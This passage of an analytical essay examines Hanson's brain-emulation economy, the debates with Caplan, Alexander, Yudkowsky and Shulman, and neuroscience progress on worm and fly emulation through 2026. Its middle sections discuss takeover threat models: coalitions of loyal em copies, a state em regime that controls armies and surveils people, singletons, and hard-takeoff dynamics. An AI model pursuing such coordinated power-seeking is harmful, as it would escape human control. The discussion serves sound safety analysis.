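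Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur as a part of their lives they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. A plumber who saw it as a death would presumably refuse to make spurs, and would lose business to plumbers who made them.

### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson assumed in the book that the em economy would double every month, compared with about every fifteen years today. His main reason is that factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. At present, giving one worker a thousand machines instead of five hundred doesn't help much. If a factory could also make another worker to run the extra machines, output could double.

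Hanson estimated the doubling time in two ways. One, which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, uses the time today's factories and machine shops take to make a quantity of machines like those they contain, about one to three months. The other is based on past jumps in growth. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, growth became about 250 times faster when farming replaced hunting, and about 60 times faster when industry replaced farming. Hanson concluded that another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing fifteen years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so the historical pattern supports slower growth than he concluded. He also admitted on Overcoming Bias that the published article opened too boldly, and that his last draft had said only that such a change "may" follow.

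An em economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. After two years, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, it could have outgrown the human economy by a factor of thousands to billions. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, a month would feel like 83 years, so the em economy would seem to grow more slowly than ours does to us.

Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules or shortages of natural resources could prevent it, as could any crucial task that ems did badly and humans had to do for them. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles had delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. Caplan replied that monthly doubling means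 overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks. He gave ems a 1 percent chance of emerging within a century. If they did, he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that they would make the economy double monthly.

Two past jumps are too few to establish a pattern, and Caplan is right that every input has to keep up. If the economy doubled every month, it would double 24 times in the two years it might take to build a power station. But a one-in-a-million chance is far too low. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that Caplan seemed to agree that standard growth models can predict much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. That makes some acceleration likely, even if a month is a poor guess at the doubling time.

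Hanson had modest confidence in the book as a whole. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he expected his analysis to "usefully inform" at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent after allowing for the chance that they fail. That is a loose standard, and the analysis could meet it even if many of its details were wrong.

### Caplan's docile slaves

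Caplan mainly objected to Hanson's view of which people employers would copy. He asked why employers who could choose from billions wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He also expected the law to give ems little protection. On Econlib (2016), he argued that most people wouldn't regard ems as human and would treat them much as they treat video game characters. He later clarified that he thought most ems, though not all, would effectively be slaves with little human personality.

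Hanson had already allowed for something like this in 2008, when he wrote that if docile minds turned out to be the most productive, the robot world might consist mainly of trillions of copies of a few of them. But he didn't expect docile minds to be the most productive. He argued that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that nobody gets good work out of such people by threatening them with pain. Caplan replied that this evidence comes from workers who can quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit and built a bomb quickly because they feared execution. He added that slave owners often punished people for missing targets they could never have met, whereas an owner with many copies of one worker would know exactly what that worker could do.

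This last point is Caplan's strongest, because it follows from the ability to copy ems. But low wages would remove much of the reason to own slaves. In year 14 of the invented example, an owner who pays no wages still spends $7,500 a year on hardware, and a free em might do the job for only a little more. Hanson also pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people to become ems would have to either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

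Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, disputed Hanson's reading of the history of slavery. Hansen said he had no idea what an em was, but objected that some statements in Hanson's quick review of the literature were wrong and others contestable.

Caplan and Hanson also tried to measure how much of the book depended on this disagreement. Caplan had said that at least 90 percent of its details would be wrong if ems were docile slaves, so Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan concluded that Hanson was 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four of Caplan's comments as misreadings or not really judgments of accuracy. Of the remaining 19 judgments, 12 (63 percent) were disagreements. Six of those depended on ems being robot-like, and without them the figure falls to about 31 percent. This suggests that a single premise about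 em personality accounts for about half of Caplan's disagreements with the book's details, though five pages and one critic can't show whether the book is right.

### Alexander's tweaks

Alexander liked the book, but he thought Hanson had kept the ems human so that readers could relate to them. They still form clans, fall in love and go on holiday. He also thought Hanson held AI and emulation to different standards. Hanson had asked AI experts how far their fields had come, but as far as Alexander could tell, he hadn't asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning and simulation would be ready. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he claimed more expertise on what would happen if ems came than on how likely they were.

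The more serious disagreement was about what employers could do to an em's mind. Hanson had suggested that ems might accept tweaks that suppress their interest in sex. Alexander answered that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do that. Stimulants would be safer for ems than for humans, because an em has no body to damage and its owner can restore it from a backup. Employers could test each tweak on thousands of identical copies. They might even control the reward centres of their workers' brains and produce ems that never wanted to think about anything but their task.

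Hanson thought that such workers would lose out to more ordinary ones. People who take breaks get more done, and a wandering mind sometimes notices a problem that a focused one would miss. Friendships and office politics matter at work too. He gave the example of Alexander, who has a demanding job and also writes long, careful essays. Hanson thought employers in an em economy would want to copy someone like that almost unchanged.

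Tom West, a reader of Caplan's review, suggested keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness. Hanson replied on Econlib that no known part of the brain could be removed to do this while leaving the rest working. West agreed, but couldn't imagine people learning to emulate brains without learning far more about how every part works, especially with an unlimited supply of ems to experiment on.

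Hanson has the better argument about crude tweaks, since a drug that helps someone concentrate for an afternoon may make her a worse colleague over a year. His argument is less convincing about what researchers could achieve with time. The em era in his book lasts a year or two of calendar time, but a team of ems working at a thousand times human speed would have 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years to study minds that they could copy, alter and restore at will.

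## Whether minds copied from humans would stay human-like

An em of the tax lawyer would begin with her memories, habits and values. A world that started with her could still end up far from human in three ways. Engineers might edit her mind. Competition might favour copies whose values few people share today. Or she might stay much as she was and help to build an AI that inherits nothing from her. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent the others.

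### Making an em cheaper and making her different

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) expected that stripping needless detail out of the first em would make it much cheaper to run, while Yudkowsky thought that anyone who could make ems a thousand times cheaper could also upgrade them. They seem to have had different ways of cutting the cost in mind. If a simple rule for how strongly each synapse responds works as well as tracking every molecule, the em becomes far cheaper to run and its mind stays the same. Engineers can find such a rule without knowing what the synapse is for.

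Once the needless detail is gone, saving more computation requires changing how the emulated person remembers or reasons, and Yudkowsky's argument about such changes is persuasive. Someone who can replace her memory with an equivalent that needs a thousandth of the computation must know what her memory does, and can presumably give her a better one. Nobody knows how much computation can be saved harmlessly. Hanson himself expected that some groups in an em economy would eventually try "larger reorganizations" of em minds, though he thought good ones would be very hard to find.

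Engineers could also change an em without understanding her, by testing tweaks on many copies as Alexander proposed. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had already suggested mimicking drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes. He thought most such experiments would leave the em impaired or mentally ill, but a few would make her more productive. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, compared the brain to spaghetti code but argued that people could try variations on it, as evolution had. She warned that edited brains could "become inhuman fast".

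Small losses that the sanity checks miss add up. Nobody can measure values in percentages, but if each accepted edit removed 1 percent of what remained of the lawyer's original values, she would have about 13 percent of them left after 200 edits.

### Which copies get made

Competition could change the population of ems even if nobody edited any of them. In 1994 Hanson argued that cheap copying would again make Darwinian selection a powerful influence on human values. He thought our wants, such as comfort, friendship and adventure, had suited the conditions our ancestors lived in, and that given enough generations, selection should replace them with wants that suit our own conditions. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, had averaged nine children per family for a century, and a group like that might eventually make up most of the population. But a few centuries allow only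 about a dozen human generations, and the world changes too fast for selection at that pace to keep up.

A factory can copy uploads as fast as someone will pay for them, and the copies are ready to work at once. Each copy starts with exactly its original's values, whereas a child inherits some of its parents' values and rejects others.

Hanson expected that as wages fell, the people who kept copying themselves would be those who could do the work, would accept the lowest wages, and valued life even when it was hard. Investors would speed up this selection by lending to capable people with the most "extreme and pliable" values, since they would be the most likely to repay. He expected the values of a few such people to dominate soon. After that, values could evolve only as fast as they drifted with age or adjusted to extreme circumstances.

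This early selection can't produce anything inhuman, because the only candidates are people who already exist. On Yudkowsky's map, the population would shrink from the whole human dot to a few points near its edge. It would leave the dot only if new kinds of mind appeared among the candidates.

In the long run, Hanson expected selection to favour the lineages that earned the highest return on their investments in copies, skills and leisure. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would become a smaller share of the population, as would those who made too many copies for companionship and ran short of money. Leisure would survive to the extent that it paid for itself. Wanting children would be a handicap, because an adult copy costs far less than raising a child, but Hanson thought this might be the hardest desire to change.

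This slower kind of selection may not have much time to work, because the em era in Hanson's later book lasts only a year or two. Suppose, for example, that one lineage in a thousand reinvests everything and doubles each month, while the rest spend something on frills and grow by 80 percent a month. The thrifty lineage would take about five and a half years to outnumber the others. If the others grew by only 20 percent a month, it would take a little over 13 months. The initial choice of whom to scan and copy might therefore shape em values more than all the competition that followed.

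Selection becomes much more dangerous when minds can also be edited. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explored how unchecked evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating what people value. Salamon described how this could happen if job skills were engineered separately from the other traits that now come with them. If someone could copy a lawyer's knowledge of tax without her sense of humour, and the result cost less to run, competition would favour it. Hanson's ems are safe from this as long as nobody can separate a mind's skills from its other traits.

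### A milder fear of death

In his 1994 article, Hanson had already described an attitude like that of the plumber who doesn't regard the end of a spur as a death. He expected selection to favour uploads who would risk a copy on a venture that would probably fail, and who thought of losing the copy as like being too drunk to remember a party.

Hanson used much the same example in 2008. In his post *Two Visions Of Heritage*, which traced what each age inherits from the last, he said that our beliefs and values should keep changing as that inheritance grew. Yudkowsky remarked that Hanson didn't seem very upset about this, and asked him to name such a change and to say whether he would regard any as a disaster. He also asked what good thing Hanson expected the future to contain if almost nobody in it valued that thing for its own sake. If the answer was "nothing", Yudkowsky said, people should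 take almost any risk to prevent such a future.

In his reply, printed in the book, Hanson said his vision was "of a universe as it is", not as he wanted it to be. As an example of a change, he described ems who were only mildly upset at death when many of their other recent copies were still alive. He could see why they would feel that way, and it didn't seem terrible to him.

This example doesn't settle the matter, because an em might mind death less without having changed her values. People today dread death partly because it ends everything they remember and every plan they have. An em who dies while a copy made that morning lives on loses only an afternoon. Yudkowsky was asking about changes in what people want for its own sake, such as a future in which nobody cares about music or about one another. But he made the alternatives starker than they need to be. A visitor from 1700 would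 find many of our values shocking but would still recognise love, jokes and grief. If ems' values drifted that far, some of us would be disappointed, but the universe would still have value in it.

### A coalition of copies

Indifference to one's own deletion could also make ems much better at acting together. Carl Shulman, commenting on Hanson's emulation scenario, supposed that the leading project scanned smart people with the relevant skills and a common ideology. Copying them would give the project millions of workers with "initially exactly shared aims", where previously it could have hired from a pool of thousands of experts. The copies could buy up computers in several countries, make themselves more efficient, and use their wealth to lobby governments. Shulman called this an easy way to build a cartel of unprecedented cohesion and size.

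He also described a version run by a state. The state would scan only people of proven loyalty, test copies of them to destruction, and regularly replace the working copies with old saved ones so that their values couldn't drift. These ems would control the army's robots and watch the population, and might extend their rule to the rest of the planet.

Hanson thought that a for-profit project would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that these people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" he asked. He also thought that learning to modify human nature very much would take time. In 1994 he had written that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, and that an upload in a family of a million copies should try even harder to be different.

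Twins are a poor model for new copies because they have led separate lives from the start, whereas two copies of the lawyer made this morning share all her memories up to then. Even so, the copies may come into conflict within hours. If she most wants her own flat and her own husband, both copies will want the same flat and the same husband. A coalition therefore needs originals who care most about something outside themselves, such as a country or a doctrine. Shulman chose his hypothetical recruits on that basis.

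Shulman called it "a big if" whether profit would decide who was scanned. He very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a firm in private hands. Hanson told him that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He argued that emulation was no more winner-take-all than most technologies that displace competitors by lowering costs, and that people would adopt it for the same reason, because it was profitable. Nuclear weapons were different, he said, because they are only good for war. Shulman answered that he wasn't calling for an attack on anyone. He wanted treaties backed by inspections, because without them the world would have to trust the motives of whoever was ahead.

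Both men were arguing about minds with entirely human motives. If Shulman was right, the danger would come from copies that resembled their loyal human originals too closely. A mind can therefore be close to ours in all four senses and still be dangerous to us.

### Superorganisms

Shulman developed the idea in a talk at Oxford on 27 January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and in his paper of the same year. He defined a *superorganism* as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. Ant and bee colonies are the closest parallels in nature.

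Shulman thought superorganisms would be more productive than ems who wanted to go on existing. An employer could save an emulated lawyer at her most alert moment of the week and start every short-lived copy from that state. He estimated that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. Employers could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best pupil as the template for the next round, and delete the others. Frequent deletion would also stop the copies' values from drifting.

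Some people might agree to this. Shulman cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying you survive, and slightly fewer towards saying you die. He also suggested that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her projects.

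Competition would then favour superorganisms, because with wages at subsistence, even a modest advantage would let them outbid other ems for the hardware that ems need to live. War would favour them too. Suppose a country can destroy its rival by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90 percent of its own inhabitants. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but Shulman argued that a superorganism could replace its losses with fresh copies and regard them as no worse than an ordinary day's deletions.

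Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that winning groups often enforce shared values on a small scale but rarely on a large one. The parts of one brain agree better than the members of a family, and a firm's employees agree better than a nation's citizens. This suggests that agreement takes more effort as groups grow. A group that kept restoring a single version of one em would also lose what its copies had learned, because skills from different jobs may not combine in one mind. Ems could get most of the benefits of coordination from property, contracts and trade. An em could even agree, before she came into existence, that her life would end when she could no longer pay for it.

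He accepted that workers copied from one highly trained em would find it a bit easier to agree with one another, but he saw no reason for this to produce a single worldwide organisation. One of his readers added that shared values aren't enough, because ems who all believed that the individual comes first would share a value without forming a superorganism.

Forgetting seems to be an especially serious drawback for the armies and police forces in Shulman's scenario. If a policewoman's superiors restore her from the same file every evening, she will never turn against them, but she will never get to know her district either. Longer gaps between restorations would let her learn more but would also let her loyalties shift. Shulman's method can keep an em's values close to her original's indefinitely, mainly because it stops her from changing as a person.

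Shulman thought superorganisms would increase some risks and reduce others. They would make it easier to set up a *singleton*, a single power that governs the whole world, which might hold terrible values. But a singleton could also stop the kind of competition that forces everyone to accept edits that risk insanity or changed values. He described how rival governments might enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams of ems, restored regularly so that they couldn't carry secrets home. He thought competition might already have given ems "quite inhuman values" by then, and suggested choosing, testing and raising the first ones with great care.

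### Ems who improve ems

How long would human-like ems last before something else replaced them? That depends partly on how quickly ems could do research, for which Shulman had offered a small model in his guest post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (22 November 2008). Let *s* be the stock of knowledge about emulation, measured in researcher-years of work already done. Let *h* be the amount of hardware the project has, and let *e* be its efficiency, meaning the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

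d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

In words, knowledge grows at a rate equal to the number of ems at work, and this number depends on what earlier research has found. Shulman held *h* fixed in the short run and didn't specify *e*(*s*).

As an invented example, let *e* = *c* · *s*^*p*, where *c* is a constant and *p* measures how well research pays off. Doubling the stock of knowledge multiplies efficiency by about 1.4 if *p* is 1/2, by 2 if *p* is 1, and by 4 if *p* is 2. With *s*₀ as the starting stock, the solutions are

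- for *p* = 1/2, *s* = (√*s*₀ + *hct*/2)², which is polynomial growth
- for *p* = 1, *s* = *s*₀ · exp(*hct*), which is steady doubling
- for *p* = 2, *s* = *s*₀ / (1 − *hcs*₀*t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*hcs*₀)

Suppose the project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 10,000 emulated researchers. Its knowledge then grows as follows, in researcher-years:

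| Time | *p* = 1/2 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15,600 | 16,500 | 20,000 |
| 9 months | 18,900 | 21,200 | 40,000 |
| 1 year | 22,500 | 27,200 | Infinite |
| 2 years | 40,000 | 73,900 | – |
| 5 years | 122,500 | 1,480,000 | – |

An infinite value means the formula no longer describes anything real, since every mind needs some computation. The project would reach a physical limit before the end of the first year.

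Shulman argued that steady doubling needs just the right relation between *e* and *s*, and that ten times the necessary hardware would give "an immediate explosion of improvement". In his equation, more hardware speeds up the same course of events. With ten times as much, everything in the table happens in a tenth of the time, so the infinite value comes after about five weeks and the steady doubling takes 25 days instead of eight months. But no fixed amount of hardware will turn poor returns on research into good ones. Hanson expected the easy savings to run out soon, which amounts to expecting *p* to fall.

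The model also assumes that a million copies of one engineer are worth as much as a million different engineers. Hanson had noted in 1994 that copies of one person might lack the diversity of thought that creative work needs.

### What it costs to keep an em at home

Hanson's main objection was that profit from selling a product doesn't by itself make a firm better at finding new ways to get wealth. A firm with an advantage in making ems might not have an advantage in learning to make them more cheaply. Yudkowsky answered that the firm could put its own ems to work on research, and would get them for less than everyone else paid.

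Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, which is the value of what you give up by making a choice. Suppose an em costs $20,000 a year to run and rents for $100,000. A firm that uses her for its own research pays $20,000 and gives up $80,000 in profit, so she costs it $100,000, the same as she would cost anyone renting her. Hanson added that if buying wholesale from yourself were a big advantage, firms would join large cooperatives to get it, whereas conglomerates usually become more efficient when they are broken up.

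Shulman replied that only the first firm to make a cost-effective em would know how to do so, and rivals couldn't rent the em at any price until the firm chose to sell. Once it did, the design might leak, and competition would then destroy most of its profits. The firm could therefore do better by keeping its ems in-house for a while and improving them. James Miller objected that a rival with good prospects could borrow as much as it needed. Shulman agreed, as long as lenders could rely on the law to get their money back, but they might not be able to if the borrower became powerful enough to ignore the law.

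Hanson's accounting is correct for a firm that can rent out as many ems as it likes at the going rate, but it fits a monopolist less well. If renting out one more em lowers the price of all the others, the firm gives up less than $80,000 by keeping that em for its own work. The size of this advantage depends on how long the secret lasts. Hanson expected leaks, and Shulman thought a few months of secrecy would be quite ordinary.

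### From ems to AI

Better emulation software would not by itself make ems less human, but the researchers who improved it could also work on AI designed from scratch. Shulman thought a million fast copies might write a superhuman AI within a month, during which they would do about 83 million years of thinking. Hanson had concluded from his experience of AI that the problems were very hard, but no one had ever put that much effort into them.

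Salamon drew the same conclusion in her talk. She argued that if human researchers can design an AI, emulated ones can do it faster, so a world of ems is "not a stable state". She thought such a world would probably still improve our chances, because the ems could spend the extra time on safety. She said the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. A project that had a similar lead when it produced its first ems, and could run them a thousand times faster than people, would have four thousand subjective years to prepare. Hanson expected a lead of at most one year, which would give the project a thousand.

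She also mentioned Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. It drops because computers keep improving while their users don't. Ems would speed up along with their computers, so the experimental AIs they were watching wouldn't seem any faster to them over time.

All of this assumes that the leading project would use its lead to be cautious. A project that feared a rival or wanted the profits could instead use the same four thousand years to finish sooner.

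### Emulation as a safer route

In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson argued for worrying less about a sudden takeover in a world with ems. Part of his case was the suggestion that developers could match values more reliably by modelling AIs on ems. He also thought AIs would have less of a hardware advantage over ems than over us.

Suppose an AI weighs a promise much as the lawyer's em does. Its developers can give both the same dilemma and compare the steps in their reasoning as well as their answers. With an alien design they can compare only the answers, and a machine may give the right ones for the wrong reasons. But the developers first have to find out which parts of an em deal with promises. If they learn that before anyone has made an em, they may be able to build a machine that borrows from the brain without being a copy of anybody.

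This machine would be *neuromorphic AI*, which Bostrom considers the main danger of pursuing emulation. He wrote in The Conversation in 2014 that a good enough emulation could in principle keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he thought cruder attempts would come first and produce "a distorted human-ish mind", and that even before then the work would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI. Eth compares the safety of the three routes and reports that Bostrom considers the neuromorphic one the least safe. Such an AI would be messier than one designed from the ground up, and so harder to align with human values, and it wouldn't start with a person's values as an em would.

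According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* examines the supposed advantages of ems. We understand how ems would perform better than we do for other AI, though less so once they are modified, and careful designers could also make an AI easy to understand. Ems would inherit human values, but copying those values may require a more exact emulation than making a useful worker does, and humans often aren't very nice. Ems might also bring a slower and more manageable transition, but this isn't certain, and a slower transition makes it more likely that several powers will end up competing.

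Emulation also means going through two transitions, first to ems and later to AI. The second should be less explosive, since ems would already be fast and numerous. Ems might also control an AI better than we could, because the gap in ability would be smaller. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk from both is unclear.

Some invented numbers show how easily the answer changes. Suppose going straight to de novo AI carries a 25 percent risk of disaster, while ems carry a 10 percent risk and the AI they later build carries 15 percent. Going through ems is slightly safer, with a total risk of 23.5 percent (1 − 0.90 × 0.85). But suppose half of all attempts at emulation lead to neuromorphic AI instead, which carries a 40 percent risk. The expected risk of trying for emulation rises to about 32 percent, which is worse than the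 25 percent risk of going straight to de novo AI.

The case for emulation as a hedge is therefore strongest for someone who doubts that unaided humans can learn to control AI and who isn't very worried about spillover into AI research. Salamon thought it was at least worth investigating whether to speed up brain research, but she was most uncertain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which also help people build brain-like AI. On Bostrom's analysis, promoting emulation makes more sense if it and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, because a push could then change the order. If emulation is decades behind, the same push would mostly give AI developers better neuroscience, and there would be no emulations to help control what they built.

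## Which came first: brain emulation and AI since 2008

In November 2008, when Hanson described the first em going on sale, biologists had mapped the complete nervous system of only one animal, a worm a millimetre long. By late 2026 they had also mapped the fruit fly's. Nobody has made a faithful emulation of either. In those eighteen years, trained networks have learned to do much of the desk work that Hanson expected ems to take over.

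In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap and found large gains. The cost of reconstructing one neuron from microscope images fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, because microscopes got faster and AI now does much of the tracing. Researchers can also record about a hundred times as much data per second from live brains. But they have never recorded over 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while catching every spike, the brief pulse most neurons use to signal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

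### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from ion channels to muscles. Its virtual worm can crawl, but signals run only from neurons to body, so it can't sense touch. It also doesn't learn or follow a scent. Zanichelli and colleagues mostly blame missing data. Biologists had directly measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to use values from other species.

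BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does send signals in both directions. It simulates 136 of the neurons in detail, in a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and filled in the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. A program set the strengths of the synapses, which the team hadn't measured, by adjusting them until the network's activity resembled recordings from live worms.

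Forty years after the first map, one of the most advanced models of the worm covers less than half of its neurons and performs one kind of movement. The scan and the computer that Hanson's plan needed have been available for the worm for years, but good cell models have not.

### The fly

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. BrainFacts' *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome* describes the consortium as a mixture of scientists, volunteers and AI tools. Software traced the cells, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

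Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model the same year, and they did it with remarkably few assumptions. Let *A*ᵢⱼ be the number of synapses from neuron *j* onto neuron *i*. The strength of the connection is then

*w*ᵢⱼ = *W* · *s*ⱼ · *A*ᵢⱼ

where *s*ⱼ is +1 if neuron *j* excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and *W* is one constant for the entire brain. Each neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Every neuron has the same threshold. The team chose *W* so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

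They then stimulated taste neurons and touch-sensitive antenna neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments where researchers had watched, silenced or switched on particular cells in real flies. About 91 percent of the model's 164 predictions were correct. Because the team had fitted only one number, this is strong evidence that wiring alone determines a lot of what these circuits do.

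But the two circuits, for feeding and grooming, were already well studied. The model's neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. Flies may be an unusually favourable case too. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring drives their function, while learning shapes much more of the activity in a mammal's cortex.

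A second model, by Lappalainen and colleagues, covers about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from microscope images and set the unknown properties of each cell type by training the model to detect motion in film clips. The model's cells came to respond to movement in many of the ways that real ones do. When the team gave connections the wrong sign, the model performed much worse. Here too, much of the model's success came from the wiring, but the other properties came from training on a task the researchers had picked.

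### What the wiring leaves out

A *connectome* is a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections. In the roadmap's notation, it records part of the brain's state *x* but very little of the rule *f* that turns one state into the next.

Two neurons with identical connections can behave quite differently if one has more of a certain ion channel, and electron microscope images show almost nothing about ion channels. They also don't show how much current a synapse passes or how long it delays a signal, and they often miss gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neighbouring cells.

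Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. The worm makes over 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 pairings between them and their receptors. Randi and colleagues tested how much this matters by switching on one neuron at a time and watching the rest. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head and found that signals often didn't flow as expected from the wiring, because some travelled outside the synapses.

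An emulation would also have to reproduce learning, which keeps changing the connections after the scan. If engineers copied the tax lawyer's wiring perfectly but left out the rules by which it changes, her em might remember every client she had when she was scanned but never learn a new client's name.

Even among worms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between individuals, and nobody knows which differences affect behaviour. This is a bigger problem for emulating a particular person than for emulating a generic worm.

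### How anyone would know it worked

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write just as the diarist does, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

Researchers can test a model against brain activity they held back when fitting it, silence a neuron in both the model and the animal and compare the effects, or put the model in a virtual body. None of these tests is enough alone, because different parameter settings can give similar outputs. Interventions such as silencing a neuron are the most informative, particularly when they are unlike anything used to build the model, because a model that is right for the wrong reasons tends to fail on them.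 The field has no agreed set of tests, and no existing model did well on all ten dimensions scored in the review.

Behaviour in a virtual body is the weakest of these tests. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a digital fly that walks and flies convincingly. A network trained to copy real flies' movements controls it, and no part of that network comes from a connectome.

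### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, the head of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, the accompanying video shows a virtual fly wandering around a sandpit looking for banana and stopping to groom itself, next to a cloud of flickering dots in the shape of a fly's brain.

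Eon had connected Shiu's model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body that other researchers had built from X-ray scans. DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains the loop between brain and body, which repeats every 15 milliseconds. When the simulated fly touches food or gets dust on its antennae, the software injects current into the matching sensory neurons. Activity spreads through the model brain, and the software reads a few neurons that carry commands to the body in a real fly. Two of them steer, another sets the walking speed, and the proboscis neuron from Shiu's experiments makes the fly eat.

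A real fly's brain sends such commands to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, whose circuits turn them into movements of each leg. The FlyWire map didn't include the cord, so Eon's software had to turn "left" or "faster" into leg movements by other means. The simulated fly's walk, the most lifelike thing in the video, is therefore poor evidence about the brain model.

Andregg also claimed 91 percent behavioural accuracy, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). This appears to be Shiu's figure from 2024, which was the share of correct predictions that a model without a body made about two circuits. Two neuroscientists, Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal and Alexander Bates of Harvard, found the company's evidence insufficient for such a large claim. The Decoder's *Startup claims first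 full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released code for the brain model but not for the new part, the link to the body.

Even one of Eon's advisers, Brain Preservation Foundation president Kenneth Hayworth, objected. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he wrote that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, and that it had ignored him. Two days after Andregg's post, Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) was more modest, calling the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step.

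About two weeks later, other researchers illustrated the problem with what they called a digital sphinx. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they used a neural network based on the roundworm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six of them, and the ability to walk must have come from the training. This doesn't prove that Eon's fly moves for reasons unrelated to its connectome, but it does mean that a video of a walking fly can't show whether anyone has copied a fly's brain.

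A map that includes the nerve cord now exists. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports that it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the most neurons in any brain map so far. By September 2026 enthusiasts had used it to make virtual flies that traded cryptocurrency and played the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault concluded that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. He judged that "we have not uploaded flies", but thought the nerve cord could make much better simulations possible.

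### From a fly to a person

The largest piece of mammal brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse while it watched videos, so this is a rare case of wiring and activity from the same animal. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected just over 1,700 of the axons.

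| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All of it, in several animals | Crawl, and zigzag towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | The whole brain, and in one male the nerve cord too | Predict feeding and grooming circuits |
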